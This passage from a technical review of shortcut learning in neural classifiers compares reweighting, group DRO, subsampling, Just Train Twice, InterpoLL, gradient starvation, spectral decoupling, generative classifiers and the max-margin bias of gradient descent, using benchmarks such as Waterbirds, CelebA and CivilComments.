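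The effect faded slowly, often long after the network had reached perfect training accuracy. A language model normally fine-tuned for three or four passes over the data needed more than 100 before its predictions settled. An L2 penalty, which discourages large weights, preserved some of the effect. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not, presumably because it doesn't stop the weights from growing. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated experiments of this kind and reached consistent conclusions. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) analyzes the effect formally.

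Byrd and Lipton weighted classes, and their data had no designated shortcut. However, Sagawa and colleagues found much the same with group DRO. With ordinary settings and training to convergence, it scored 41.1% on the worst group of CelebA, exactly as ERM did. Once the loss is close to zero on every example, it is close to zero in every group, so the highest group loss gives the network little reason to change. (On Waterbirds, group DRO still reached 76.9% against 60.0% for ERM, so the effect had not vanished entirely.)

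One response is to prevent the network from fitting every training example. When Sagawa and colleagues raised the L2 penalty by several orders of magnitude, group DRO reached 84.6% on the worst group of Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA. Stopping training early worked about as well, giving 86.0% and 88.3%. Regularisation alone did not help. With the same strong penalty, ERM scored only 21.3% on the worst group of Waterbirds, because it kept its average loss low at the expense of the rare pictures. The group weights determine which errors count most in the loss, but they have a lasting effect only if the network cannot avoid making some errors.

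This reply makes the remedy harder to use. Byrd and Lipton point out that the effective weighting depends on the strength of the penalty, and nobody has a principled way to choose one given the other. Small groups also remain harder to generalise from. Sagawa and colleagues partly corrected for this by adding C/√n to the loss of a group with n examples, where C is a constant they tuned. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, though average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

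Subsampling avoids the difficulty, since the discarded examples can't regain their influence later. In the table above, it loses only 1.5 points with weak regularisation, while reweighting loses 12. Idrissi and colleagues also note that reweighting with early stopping resembles subsampling. Their best reweighted CelebA model had trained on only 44% of the majority examples when it was stopped.

### Larger models and the cost of memorising

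If reweighting fails because the network can fit every training example, then a larger network should make the failure worse. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, tested this by training networks of different widths on CelebA with the reweighted loss. The narrowest had a worst-group test error of 25.6%. As width increased, the training error fell to zero and the average test error also fell, but the worst-group test error rose above 60%. On Waterbirds, they trained a classifier on random combinations of features from a pretrained network. The lowest worst-group error was 26.6%, with only 90 combinations. Models large enough to fit every training picture had worst-group errors of at least 42.4%.

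One explanation is that large models prefer solutions that require memorising fewer examples. A model that uses the shortcut must memorise the examples that conflict with it, while a model that uses the core feature must memorise every example on which that feature is misleading. If the core feature is noisy and few examples conflict with the shortcut, using the shortcut requires less memorisation.

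They make this precise with a linear model in which each example has a core feature, a shortcut and a long vector of random noise. The noise vectors of different examples are nearly at right angles, so the model can memorise an example by putting weight along its noise vector, which changes the score of that example and almost no other. With log loss and a vanishing penalty, training selects the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1, and each memorised example adds to their size. The squared size of the weights is at most a constant plus a multiple of the number of conflicting examples if the model relies on the shortcut, and at least a multiple of the total number of examples if it relies on the core feature.

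The theorem covers an extreme case in which at least 2,000 of every 2,001 examples are aligned and a classifier using only the core feature would misclassify at least 16% of them. With enough noise dimensions, the worst-group error is then at least 2/3. In a comparable setting without noise dimensions, a classifier trained on the reweighted loss has a worst-group error below 1/4.

Simulations with less extreme numbers support the explanation. Larger models no longer had higher worst-group error when Sagawa and colleagues either removed the signal from the shortcut or made the aligned and conflicting groups the same size.

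This result counts against the simplest version of the view. The reweighted loss gives the shortcut no advantage, yet large models still use it. Their reliance on a rule depends on how many exceptions it leaves, regardless of how heavily the loss weighs them. But this also suggests how the view might cover data with a supposedly perfect core feature. In Waterbirds, the background has about 240 exceptions. If the best bird detector a network can learn misclassifies more than 240 training pictures, then relying on the background leaves less to memorise, even though the bird always determines the label. This is the same comparison as in the log-odds example, where the cue with fewer errors wins.

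Removing majority examples changes that comparison, because it reduces the number of exceptions to the core feature while leaving the conflicting examples in place. On CelebA, a large network trained on the 3.4% of the data left after subsampling had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. The best small network, trained on all the data with reweighting, had a worst-group error of 25.6% and an average error of 11.3%. After subsampling, larger models had lower worst-group and average errors than smaller ones. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that balancing by discarding data helps maximum-margin classifiers when the features have heavy tails.

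### Finding the conflicting examples without labels

All of these remedies require knowing which training examples conflict with the shortcut, and labelling them by hand is expensive. Several methods instead infer them from how well a first model does on each example, on the assumption that the model relies on the shortcut and so does badly on conflicting ones.

Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a model by ERM for a few passes and records which training examples the model gets wrong. It then trains a second model on a dataset in which each of those examples appears several times. If r is 0.95 and the first model errs on exactly the conflicting examples, including each of them 19 times balances the data.

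Learning from Failure, the method of Nam and colleagues, trains two networks side by side. The first trains on generalised cross-entropy, which pushes it towards the shortcut. The second trains on log loss, with each example weighted by the first network's log loss divided by the sum of both networks' log losses. If a conflicting example has a loss of 3.0 under the first network and 0.5 under the second, its weight is 0.86. An aligned example with losses of 0.05 and 0.5 gets a weight of 0.09.

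Correct-n-Contrast (CnC) uses the first model's predictions as a stand-in for the shortcut. A second network learns to give similar internal representations to examples that share a label but received different predictions, and to separate examples that received the same prediction but have different labels. CnC aims to remove the shortcut from the representation, which reweighting doesn't attempt directly.

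InterpoLL, a more recent method from Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, mixes the two kinds of example. A small language model first sorts the training examples into those it gets right, which count as aligned, and those it gets wrong, which count as conflicting. Whenever the main model processes an aligned example, the method picks a random conflicting example with the same label and blends their representations:

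z = (1 − λ) × (aligned representation) + λ × (conflicting representation),

with λ drawn evenly between 0 and 0.5. If the representation stores the two features in a simple additive way, the core feature keeps its full value. The shortcut shrinks to 1 − 2λ times its original value, or half of it on average. The aligned examples then offer less reward for using the shortcut. Conflicting examples stay as they are, and reversing the direction of the blend lowered accuracy on them.

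The main test used MultiNLI, where high word overlap between the two sentences is another shortcut, since it usually means the second follows from the first. HANS is a test set in which word overlap is misleading.

| Method | Accuracy on MultiNLI | Accuracy on HANS | CivilComments, minority groups | Training time on MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 84.9 | 62.4 | 63.5 | 4 hours |
| Group DRO | 84.3 | 72.5 | 69.5 | not reported |
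| JTT | 84.1 | 71.8 | 69.9 | 8 hours |
| CnC | 83.1 | 72.4 | 70.1 | 39 hours |
| InterpoLL | 84.6 | 75.6 | 73.9 | 5 hours |

These are the developers' own figures, but the gain of three to four points over the next best method is several times the variation between their runs. InterpoLL also does better than group DRO, which has the true group labels, and this suggests that knowing the groups is only part of the problem.

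Two other recent methods change the representation. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) learns a transformation that moves shortcut features to a neutral value and leaves core features unchanged. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) splits the worst-group error of a simple model into two terms, one that rises as the classifier aligns with the shortcut and one that falls as it aligns with the core feature. It then trains the network to align less with the shortcut and more with the core feature.

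Methods that sort examples by a first model's mistakes rely on that model learning the shortcut before the core feature. Whether it does depends on the data. Deng and colleagues analyse a two-layer network which, with r at 0.95, learns the shortcut first if the core feature's strength is below about 97% of the shortcut's. If the core feature is stronger, the network learns it first, and the errors no longer identify the conflicting examples. JTT also has to stop its first model early, because a ResNet-50 trained to convergence on Waterbirds makes no training errors.

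Even a model that relies on the shortcut makes mistakes for other reasons, such as a wrong label or a blurred picture. Suppose the first model misclassifies all 240 conflicting pictures in Waterbirds and 2% of the others. More than a quarter of the pictures it flags are then aligned, and the second model will train heavily on them. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) objects more generally that most methods give each example a single score, such as its loss, and that the shortcut dominates this score early in training. The score therefore can't also measure how clearly the core feature appears in the example.

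In reply, Korakakis and colleagues measured what share of the true conflicting examples their first models found. It was between 92.7% and 97.1% across four language datasets and four kinds of first model. This is good evidence that the assumption holds for some well-known shortcuts in text. But the figure doesn't measure how many of the flagged examples were really aligned, and researchers already knew that models take the shortcut on these datasets.

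JTT's results were less consistent in the comparison by Idrissi and colleagues. Its worst-group accuracy was higher than ERM's on CivilComments (67.8% against 61.3%), about the same on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, and lower on CelebA (75.6% against 79.7%), with large variation between runs. JTT also still needed group labels, because the researchers used them on held-out data to choose the settings. When they chose by average accuracy instead, JTT's worst-group accuracy fell by 19.7 points on average, a larger drop than for ERM or any method that balanced the groups with known labels.

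## The view that a learned shortcut cuts off the gradient for other features

A second explanation is that once a network has learned the shortcut, it fits most training examples confidently, and under log loss those examples then supply almost no gradient for learning other features. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues named this gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018).

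Every training picture in Waterbirds contains a bird, so the network could learn about birds from all of them. But once the network classifies by the background, the gradient weight of pictures whose background matches the type of bird falls from 0.5 to about 0.05. The few pictures whose background conflicts with the type of bird still have large weights, but the network overfits to them, according to *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025).

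Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, compare this to learning from a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network that follows the arrows gets every position in the book right, so little gradient remains for learning chess, although the book contains what it would need. On their view, the harm comes from not learning chess as well, rather than from learning the arrows. The remedy is to preserve the gradient for other features, which doesn't require knowing what the shortcut is.

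### The original argument

Tachet des Combes and colleagues considered a class in which every example contains one feature and a share ρ of the examples also contains a second. Neither feature ever appears in the other class, so either one is enough to identify the class with certainty. They trained a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, under strong assumptions (for instance, that each hidden unit initially responds to only one class). If A and B measure how far the network has learned the two features, and z is the weight from the hidden unit to the output, then training changes them at the rates

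rate of A = (1 − ρ) × z/(1 + exp(zA)) + ρ × z/(1 + exp(z(A + B))),

rate of B = ρ × z/(1 + exp(z(A + B))).

The network can learn the second feature (B) only from examples that also contain the first (A). As A grows, it increases the denominator in the rate at which the network learns B, which slows that learning.

Suppose training stops when the network is at least 99.99% confident on every example in the class, which takes a margin of 9.2. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that an example containing only the second feature then has a margin of at most 9.2ρ. For ρ = 0.1, the margin is at most 0.92 and the probability at most 72%, even though the feature is a perfect sign of the class.

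The bound comes more from frequency than from log loss. If every example kept a constant gradient weight, B would still grow only ρ times as fast as A, and the two margins would differ by the same factor. Log loss matters because it makes catching up so slow. For the network to reach 99% confidence on the second feature alone, its margin on the first must be at least 46, and at that margin the gradient weight is about 10⁻²⁰.

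They also ran an experiment with photographs of cats and dogs, in which they brightened the dogs and darkened the cats. A standard network classified all the test pictures correctly when they were altered in the same way, but only 43.2% of the unaltered ones. This result fits starvation but is weak evidence for it, because r was 1 and the data gave no reason to prefer ears and whiskers over brightness.

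Tachet des Combes and colleagues suggest that starvation also helps networks generalise, because a network that mainly learns frequent features doesn't fit the peculiarities of individual examples.

### A formal definition

Pezeshki and colleagues turned the idea into a definition. They assume that the task has two classes, that the analysis covers two interacting features, and that the network is so wide that its output is a linear function of its parameters throughout training. The last assumption is the neural tangent kernel setting again, but with log loss instead of squared error.

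In such a network, the gradients of the output on the training examples form a matrix. Pezeshki and colleagues multiply each example's row by its label, then use singular value decomposition to split the matrix into orthogonal features. Feature j has strength sⱼ and weight uᵢⱼ in example i. The weight is positive if the feature points to the correct label for that example. The network's response to feature j is zⱼ, and the margin on example i is the sum of uᵢⱼzⱼ over all features.

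Training minimises the total log loss plus a penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² on the parameters. At the minimum, the responses satisfy

zⱼ = (sⱼ²/λ) × Σᵢ uᵢⱼgᵢ, where gᵢ = 1/(1 + exp(mᵢ)).

Here gᵢ is the gradient weight of example i and mᵢ is its margin. The response to a feature therefore depends on the feature's own strength and on the gradient weights of the examples that contain it. If another feature becomes stronger and fits those examples better, their gradient weights fall, and so does the response to the first feature.

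This gives the definition. Feature i starves feature j if strengthening i lowers the trained network's response to j:

dzⱼ*/d(sᵢ²) < 0,

where the star marks the value at the end of training. The theorem states that when two features are slightly coupled, meaning that both have some weight in the same examples, and feature 1 is the stronger, then dz₂*/d(s₁²) < 0. The proof approximates the training equations near the point where all gradient weights are zero.

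Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate the theorem with two training examples. Feature 1 has weights of 0.8 and 0.6 in them, and feature 2 has weights of −0.6 and 0.8. The strength of feature 1 triples from 2 to 6, while that of feature 2 stays at 2. Solving the equation above with λ = 1 shows that the gradient weights fall from 0.26 on both examples to 0.06 and 0.09. The response to feature 1 rises from 1.46 to 3.62, and the response to feature 2 drops by about a quarter, from 0.21 to 0.16.

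The features in the theorem are at right angles, so at most one of them can point to the correct label in every example. The bird and the background agree in 95% of the pictures, so they overlap too much to both be features in this sense. The theorem applies instead to what remains of one after removing the part it shares with the other.

The definition also compares networks after training, although the name suggests a process during training. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem doesn't explicitly show gradients shrinking over training iterations.

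### Spectral decoupling

The formula for zⱼ suggests a remedy. The features interfere with one another because the penalty on the parameters leaves the strengths sⱼ² in the equations, and a penalty on the network's outputs removes them. Pezeshki and colleagues call this spectral decoupling. It minimises

Σᵢ [log(1 + exp(−mᵢ)) + (λ/2) f(xᵢ)²].

Since the labels are +1 and −1, f(xᵢ)² equals mᵢ². If the network can set each margin freely, as a very wide one can, the minimum is where the slope is zero for every example separately:

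1/(1 + exp(mᵢ)) = λmᵢ.

The feature strengths no longer appear, and no example's margin depends on any other's. With λ = 0.01, every example has a margin of 3.36, or 96.6% confidence. In the two-example task with λ = 0.25, the response to feature 2 is 0.21 however strong feature 1 is.

Intuitively, a network partway through training can lower the loss on an example by becoming more confident in a feature it already uses or by learning a new one. The first option also raises its confidence on all the other examples with that feature, which increases the penalty.

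The two-number model described earlier, in which the core feature adds c to every margin and the shortcut adds or subtracts a, gives a somewhat different result. With r = 0.95 and an output penalty with λ = 0.1, the gradient pulling c up when the shortcut has settled and c is still zero is 0.095, exactly as it was without the penalty.

With the penalty, the shortcut's contribution settles at 1.43 instead of 2.94. The model then classifies the conflicting examples correctly once c passes 0.76, instead of 1.81, and reaches that point in less than half the time. By the end of training, a is zero, because only the core feature can give every example the same margin. The penalty therefore works in this model mainly by limiting the shortcut's contribution, which fits better with a rival explanation that attributes the improvement to the equal margins themselves.

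### Experiments with the output penalty

Pezeshki and colleagues first tried the penalty, spectral decoupling, on points in a plane that form two interlocking crescents. A small shift in the data let a straight line separate the classes, but only by a narrow gap. A two-layer network with 500 hidden units then relied almost entirely on horizontal position, and its boundary ran very close to the points. Longer training, weight decay, dropout, batch normalisation and a different optimiser did not change this. With the penalty, the network learned a curved boundary that used both directions and left a wide margin.

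On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy on pictures with tiny changes designed to fool the network rose from 30.1% to 67.7%, while accuracy on the ordinary test pictures hardly changed (92.8% and 92.9%). This task has no designated shortcut, but the result shows that a network can have wider margins in the input without losing accuracy on ordinary pictures.

Two of the experiments involve shortcuts. One uses the version of Coloured MNIST with flipped labels, where colour agrees with the label in 10% of test images.

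| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 91.1 | 23.7 |
| Spectral decoupling | 70.0 | 68.4 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.5 | 67.1 |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5 | 73.0 |

Invariant risk minimisation searches for a rule that holds in several training sets, so it needs the two sets with different colour correlations kept separate. Spectral decoupling reached the same accuracy with the sets pooled.

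To find out how, Pezeshki and colleagues tested the trained networks on images with the digit removed and only the reversed colour left. ERM and spectral decoupling both scored 9.4%, so both had learned the colour. Invariant risk minimisation scored 49.6%, close to chance. But the ERM network was completely certain of its colour-based answers, whereas the spectral decoupling network was not, so the digit's shape could outweigh the colour when both were present. This fits well with their claim that learning the shortcut isn't the problem.

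However, they chose the settings for this experiment by accuracy on the test set, as they did for the other methods, and they call the result a probe rather than a fair measure of performance. The chosen settings switched the penalty on at step 450, which was also when the network began to overfit in the ordinary sense, so a user might be able to tell when to switch it on without seeing the shifted data.

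The other experiment used CelebA, where worst-group accuracy rose from 40.4% with ERM to 83.2% with the penalty, and average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. Group DRO, which needs group labels, reached 87.8% worst-group accuracy. The penalty's result again depended on tuning. Pezeshki and colleagues changed the penalty to (λ/2)(f(x) − γ)², which pulls the output towards γ instead of zero. They chose λ and γ separately for each hair colour, tuning all four values for the best worst-group result. Some of the gain may come from correcting class imbalance, since blond people are the rarer class and the penalty treats the classes differently.

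### A proof for a nonlinear network

Pezeshki and colleagues proved their theorem for a linearised network. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyse how an ordinary two-layer ReLU network trains with log loss when both layers learn at the same time.

Each input is a list of d entries, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two entries differ and −1 if they are equal, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). Neither of these entries predicts the label alone, so the network has to combine them. The third entry is the shortcut, which equals the label in a fraction r of the examples. The remaining entries are random. Each training step uses a fresh batch of examples, so the network can't memorise them.

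A hidden unit computes max(0, w·x) and multiplies it by an output weight. LaBonte and Muthukumar track two parts of w, the weight on the shortcut and the part that detects the XOR pattern, which they call the signal. Both start at a very small scale θ, and the learning rate is η. Training has three phases.

The first is very short, about √(log d/d)/η steps. In it, the gradient pushes each unit's shortcut weight towards the sign of its output weight, and weights that start with the opposite sign cross zero. This happens because a unit with a positive output weight helps to predict the label from the shortcut only if its shortcut weight is positive too.

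In the second phase the shortcut grows exponentially. Up to constant factors, each step adds

η × (|shortcut weight| + θ)

to the size of the shortcut weight. The signal grows in proportion to its own size as well, but the extra term for it is smaller by a factor of roughly √d. With 10,000 entries that is about a hundredfold difference, ignoring logarithms. Nothing suppresses the signal yet. It simply has a much smaller start, and the phase is over after about log(log d)/η steps, before it can get anywhere. By then the network's predictions follow the shortcut on nearly every input.

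The third phase takes up most of training, and here starvation sets in. Aligned examples have a margin close to some value γ, and conflicting ones a margin close to −γ. Each step changes the shortcut weight by roughly

η × (shortcut weight) × (r − p),

where p = 1/(1 + exp(−γ)) is the probability the network gives to the label the shortcut indicates. The shortcut therefore keeps growing as long as p is below r, though more and more slowly. Meanwhile the bound on the signal's growth contains the factor exp(−γ), which is approximately the gradient weight of a well-fitted aligned example. As the margins grow, the signal all but stops.

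LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that after about log(d)/η steps, the network's accuracy approaches 100% on aligned examples and 0% on conflicting ones as d grows. Without the shortcut, the same kind of network would have learned XOR in that time. Unlike the definition based on finished networks, this proof follows the gradients through training.

However, the theorem assumes that the share of conflicting examples, 1 − r, shrinks faster than 1/log d as the dimension d grows. Only the third phase needs this condition. By the end of that phase, γ is about log(log d), so the aligned examples have gradient weights of about 1/log d. If the conflicting examples are rarer than that, their pull against the shortcut always stays weaker than the aligned examples' pull in its favour. In a dataset with a fixed 5% of conflicting examples, the two pulls eventually balance, and the shortcut stops growing when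 p reaches r, at the same value a = log(r/(1 − r)) as in the two-number model.

For that case, LaBonte and Muthukumar offer simulations and a simplified calculation, which they describe as preliminary evidence. They trained a network with ten hidden units on inputs with 100 entries. When enough examples conflicted with the shortcut, the shortcut weights grew, overshot and began to shrink, and around step 500 several units picked up the XOR pattern. Average margins on both groups became positive. Some units specialised in the XOR pattern, but others never lost the shortcut, the same division that Qiu and colleagues saw in their parity experiments.

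The calculation follows a single unit whose shortcut has already reached its balance. The signal then grows exponentially at the rate

2r(1 − r) × log(r/(1 − r)),

where the first factor is the slowed-down pull on the core feature from the two-number model. The second is there because the unit's output weight, which the shortcut has made large, also multiplies the signal's gradient. If the signal starts at 0.01 and η is 0.05, it overtakes the shortcut after about 370 steps for r = 0.95, 1,200 for r = 0.99 and 8,100 for r = 0.999.

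So with unlimited data and a fixed share of conflicting examples, starvation seems to delay the learning of other features rather than prevent it, as in the two-number model. The proof doesn't cover memorisation, which could turn the delay into a lasting failure to learn them.

If Just Train Twice stops training its first model before the end of the second phase, the model won't yet have learned to follow the shortcut, so its errors won't identify the examples that conflict with it.

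### Classifiers that model the input

If saturation causes the problem, an objective that doesn't saturate should reduce it. An ordinary classifier learns the probability of the label given the input, p(y | x), and it can finish learning this from the background alone. A generative classifier learns the probability of the input given the label, p(x | y), so it has to account for the bird, the background and everything else in the picture, and it can always predict some detail better. To classify a picture, it computes p(x | y) for each label and applies Bayes' rule, which for equally common classes means picking the label with the highest value.

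Li, Kumar and Pathak built such classifiers for images and text. For images, they trained a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from pictures given their label. At test time, they added noise to a picture, had the model estimate that noise once for each label, and chose the label with the smallest error. For text, they put a class marker before each comment and trained a language model to predict the words that follow. They then chose the label that made the whole comment most probable.

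They compared these with ordinary classifiers on five benchmarks. Camelyon tests tumour detection in tissue slides from a hospital absent from the training data. FMoW contains satellite images, and its test images come from later years and several world regions. The table shows accuracy on data like the training data and, in the columns marked "shifted", accuracy on the worst group or the new hospital. The best-alternative column gives the highest shifted score among Learning from Failure, Just Train Twice and a method that balances the classes.

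| Dataset | ERM | Generative | ERM, shifted | Best alternative, shifted | Generative, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8 | 96.8 | 32.2 | 32.9 | 79.4 |
| CelebA | 92.4 | 91.2 | 50.5 | 68.9 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon | 95.2 | 98.3 | 78.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW | 51.1 | 62.8 | 27.5 | 31.8 | 35.8 |
| CivilComments | 90.6 | 79.8 | 53.3 | 58.1 | 61.4 |

The generative classifier did best on all five under shift, but the size of its lead on Waterbirds depends on the baseline. Li, Kumar and Pathak trained every model from random weights and chose the settings without looking at the groups. This is a realistic way to test, but it produces a very weak baseline. When Idrissi and colleagues tuned ERM by worst-group accuracy, it reached 85.5%, more than the generative classifier scored in this test.

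One test of the mechanism measured the size of the gradient on each CivilComments example during training, with toxic comments that mention Black people as the conflicting group. In the ordinary classifier, the gradient on aligned examples quickly vanished, while the gradient on conflicting examples started high and then decayed. In the generative classifier, both groups had gradients of similar size, which rose slightly over training. This is direct evidence for the first half of the starvation account, that an ordinary classifier stops learning from aligned examples. It doesn't show that the generative classifier's gradient helps it learn the core feature, since much of that gradient presumably comes from predicting grammar and word choice.

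Another of their experiments is harder to reconcile with gradient starvation. They moved the class marker to the end of the comment, so the language model learned to predict the text first and then the label from the text. The gradient from the text never runs out here either. Yet worst-group accuracy was 35.4%, compared with 35.7% when the same model was trained only to predict the label and 61.4% when the marker was at the beginning. A steady gradient for the rest of the input helped only when the classifier also used its model of the input to choose the label.

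The simplest case in Li, Kumar and Pathak doesn't depend on gradients either. They compared logistic regression with linear discriminant analysis, a generative method that fits a Gaussian to each class and computes its weights directly from averages and variances. The core feature had an average of +1 or −1 depending on the class, with a standard deviation of 0.15, and the shortcut matched the class 90% of the time. With a thousand extra inputs of pure noise, the generative method put almost no weight on the shortcut after as few as 16 examples, while logistic regression needed thousands. When they raised the core feature's standard deviation to 0.6, the generative method did worse than logistic regression on both kinds of test data.

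The reversal happens because discriminant analysis favours whichever feature varies least within a class. With plenty of data, it assigns log-odds of 4.4 to the class the shortcut indicates, however large the shortcut's values are. A core feature at its average value gives log-odds of 2/σ², where σ is its standard deviation within a class. That is 89 for σ = 0.15, so the shortcut is negligible. For σ = 0.6 it is only 5.6, and the shortcut outweighs the core feature on about 37% of the examples where the two conflict. Discriminant analysis therefore protects against the shortcut when the core feature is consistent, but otherwise it may increase reliance on the shortcut.

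### A re-examination for text

Researchers at Amazon found cases where it does the opposite. In *Generative vs Discriminative?*, Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026) object that discriminant analysis has an exact solution suited to Gaussian data, whereas logistic regression must be fitted step by step. Comparing the two therefore mixes the effect of the objective with the effect of the fitting method.

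They instead trained two neural networks on similar data with r at 0.9. One was an ordinary classifier with 17,410 parameters, and the other was MADE, a generative network with 18,440 parameters that models the inputs one after another. Both used the same optimiser and stopping rule. The ordinary classifier had higher worst-group accuracy across the amounts of data they tried, and MADE's performance fell to nearly random as they added noisy inputs. A pair of transformers gave the same ranking.

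This counts against a simple reading of the starvation view, because MADE's objective doesn't saturate and it relied on the shortcut more. Kasa and colleagues argue that a model of the whole input has to include the shortcut, so it assigns a low probability to a conflicting example under the correct label. MADE may have made this worse because it describes each input variable with a single Gaussian, while the shortcut has two peaks within a class, one for aligned examples and one for conflicting ones. As in discriminant analysis, a single Gaussian can overstate the evidence. For a cue that is right 90% of the time, the correct log-odds are 2.2, but a Gaussian fit gives up to 4.4.

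They then used SST-2, a set of sentences labelled as positive or negative. A language model rewrote the sentences so that most positive ones sounded like Gen Z slang and most negative ones like Shakespeare. In the test set, the style was random. When 90% of the training sentences followed the pattern, a generative classifier built on the language model GPT-2 had worst-group accuracy near zero, compared with about 27% for BERT, an ordinary text classifier. The gap widened steadily as the correlation rose. The two models differ in design and pretraining as well as in objective, so Kasa and colleagues treat this only as supporting evidence.

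On CivilComments, they also tested the arrangement with the label at the end. The table gives worst-group accuracy for three model sizes trained from scratch and one pretrained model.

| Classifier | 3.3 million parameters | 30 million | 120 million | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 38.1 | 43.3 | 42.2 | 44.8 |
| GPT-2, label first (generative) | 0.0 | 27.1 | 36.7 | 32.8 |
| GPT-2, label last | 3.8 | 52.9 | 54.0 | 40.6 |

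The zero for the smallest generative model probably has little to do with shortcuts. Kasa and colleagues also report that this model had an accuracy of 88.6% and a weighted F1 score of 0.833, and a model that labeled every comment non-toxic would get the same figures.

The other results contradict those of Li, Kumar and Pathak. On the same dataset, Li, Kumar and Pathak found that putting the label first raised worst-group accuracy by 26 points over putting it last, while Kasa and colleagues found that it lowered worst-group accuracy by 17 points or more in the two larger models trained from scratch. One difference is how the two teams chose among training runs. Li, Kumar and Pathak used accuracy averaged over the two classes, which gives the rare toxic comments equal weight, while Kasa and colleagues used a score dominated by the common class. Averaging over the classes favours models that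 label more comments toxic, and the generative classifier of Li, Kumar and Pathak had an overall accuracy of only 79.8%, lower than a model would get by never predicting toxicity. Some of its advantage on the worst group may therefore come from predicting toxicity more often rather than from relying less on the shortcut.

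## The view that log loss ends at a solution that uses the shortcut

Log loss might leave a model relying on the shortcut even with unlimited training time, because the solution that training approaches may itself use the shortcut. When a model can classify every training example correctly, many different settings of its weights do so, and scaling up any of these settings brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero. Gradient descent approaches one of them, the maximum-margin classifier. Puli and colleagues argue that this classifier tends to use the shortcut even when the core feature predicts the label perfectly. They propose a loss function that leads training to a different solution.

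### Where gradient descent ends up

The main result concerns linear models, whose score is f(x) = w·x, a weighted sum of the inputs. A dataset is linearly separable if some choice of weights gives every example a positive margin. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that on any such dataset, with small enough steps, the weights after t steps of gradient descent on log loss are

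w(t) = ŵ log t + remainder,

where the remainder grows much more slowly than log t. The vector ŵ is the solution to

minimise ‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every example i.

Here ‖w‖² is the squared norm, the sum of the squared weights. The weights grow forever, but the predicted labels depend only on their direction, which converges to the direction of ŵ. People call ŵ the maximum-margin classifier because, among all classifiers with the same norm, it has the largest margin on its worst training example.

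This happens because the gradient weight of a well-fitted example with margin m is close to exp(−m). An example with a margin of 10 has about 22,000 times the weight of one with a margin of 20. Late in training, nearly all of the gradient comes from the examples with the smallest margins, so gradient descent keeps raising the smallest margin.

The number of copies of an example doesn't affect ŵ, because an example that counts 62 times imposes the same constraint as one that counts once. This explains why the effect of reweighting faded in Byrd and Lipton's experiments. Subsampling does change ŵ, because it removes constraints.

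The classifier converges to its final direction very slowly. The loss falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of training steps, but the distance to that direction usually falls only in proportion to 1/log t. Going from a thousand steps to a million cuts the loss about a thousandfold but only halves the distance. A model with a tiny training loss can still be far from the maximum-margin classifier.

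Soudry and colleagues saw this as good news, because it helps explain why test accuracy can keep improving after training accuracy reaches 100%. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) gives the usual argument that when a model has more inputs than examples, infinitely many directions fit the data, and those with large margins tend to generalise well. According to *Position* (2026), researchers have extended the result to homogeneous deep networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. But generalising well here means doing well on new data like the training data, and a model that uses a shortcut can do that.

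### When the maximum-margin classifier uses the shortcut

In the two-number model, the maximum-margin classifier ignores the shortcut. The margins of aligned and conflicting examples, c + a and c − a, must both be at least 1. Using the shortcut therefore requires a larger c, so the smallest weights are c = 1 and a = 0. This is true for any correlation strength, as long as the data contain at least one example of each kind.

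Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, asked why real classifiers behave differently. They chose easy tasks, in which the core feature determines the label, the shortcut takes only two values, and the core feature and shortcut are independent within each class. In one task, they turned handwritten digits into many random features so that a linear classifier could separate 0–4 from 5–9, then added one two-valued input as the shortcut. As the correlation between the shortcut and the label in the training data grew stronger, the maximum-margin classifier did steadily worse on test data with the correlation reversed.

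They traced this to what they call a geometric skew. Fitting more digits requires larger weights, presumably because a bigger sample contains more unusual digits. Let ρ be the norm needed to fit only the conflicting examples using the core inputs, divided by the norm needed to fit all examples that way. If few examples conflict with the shortcut, ρ is small. A classifier can then save norm by using the shortcut for the aligned examples and the core inputs mainly for the conflicting ones. For a shortcut of size 1, Nagarajan and colleagues prove that its weight lies between

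1 − 2√ρ and 1/ρ − 1.

If ρ is 0.01, the shortcut's weight is at least 0.8. Reversing the shortcut then reduces a margin by at least 1.6, which is enough to turn a margin of 1 into an error. If ρ is 0.9, the weight is at most 0.11. The theorem assumes that the norm grows with the number of examples. Nagarajan and colleagues observed this growth for digits and for CIFAR-10 photographs but did not explain it.

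The same reasoning can apply to cues that don't look like shortcuts. In one experiment, most training photographs of cats and dogs had a bluish tint and a few had a greenish one, and the tint was unrelated to the animal. When every test photograph was greenish, a ResNet's accuracy still dropped by at least 20 points. Nagarajan and colleagues attribute this to a hidden correlation between the label and part of the difference between two colour channels.

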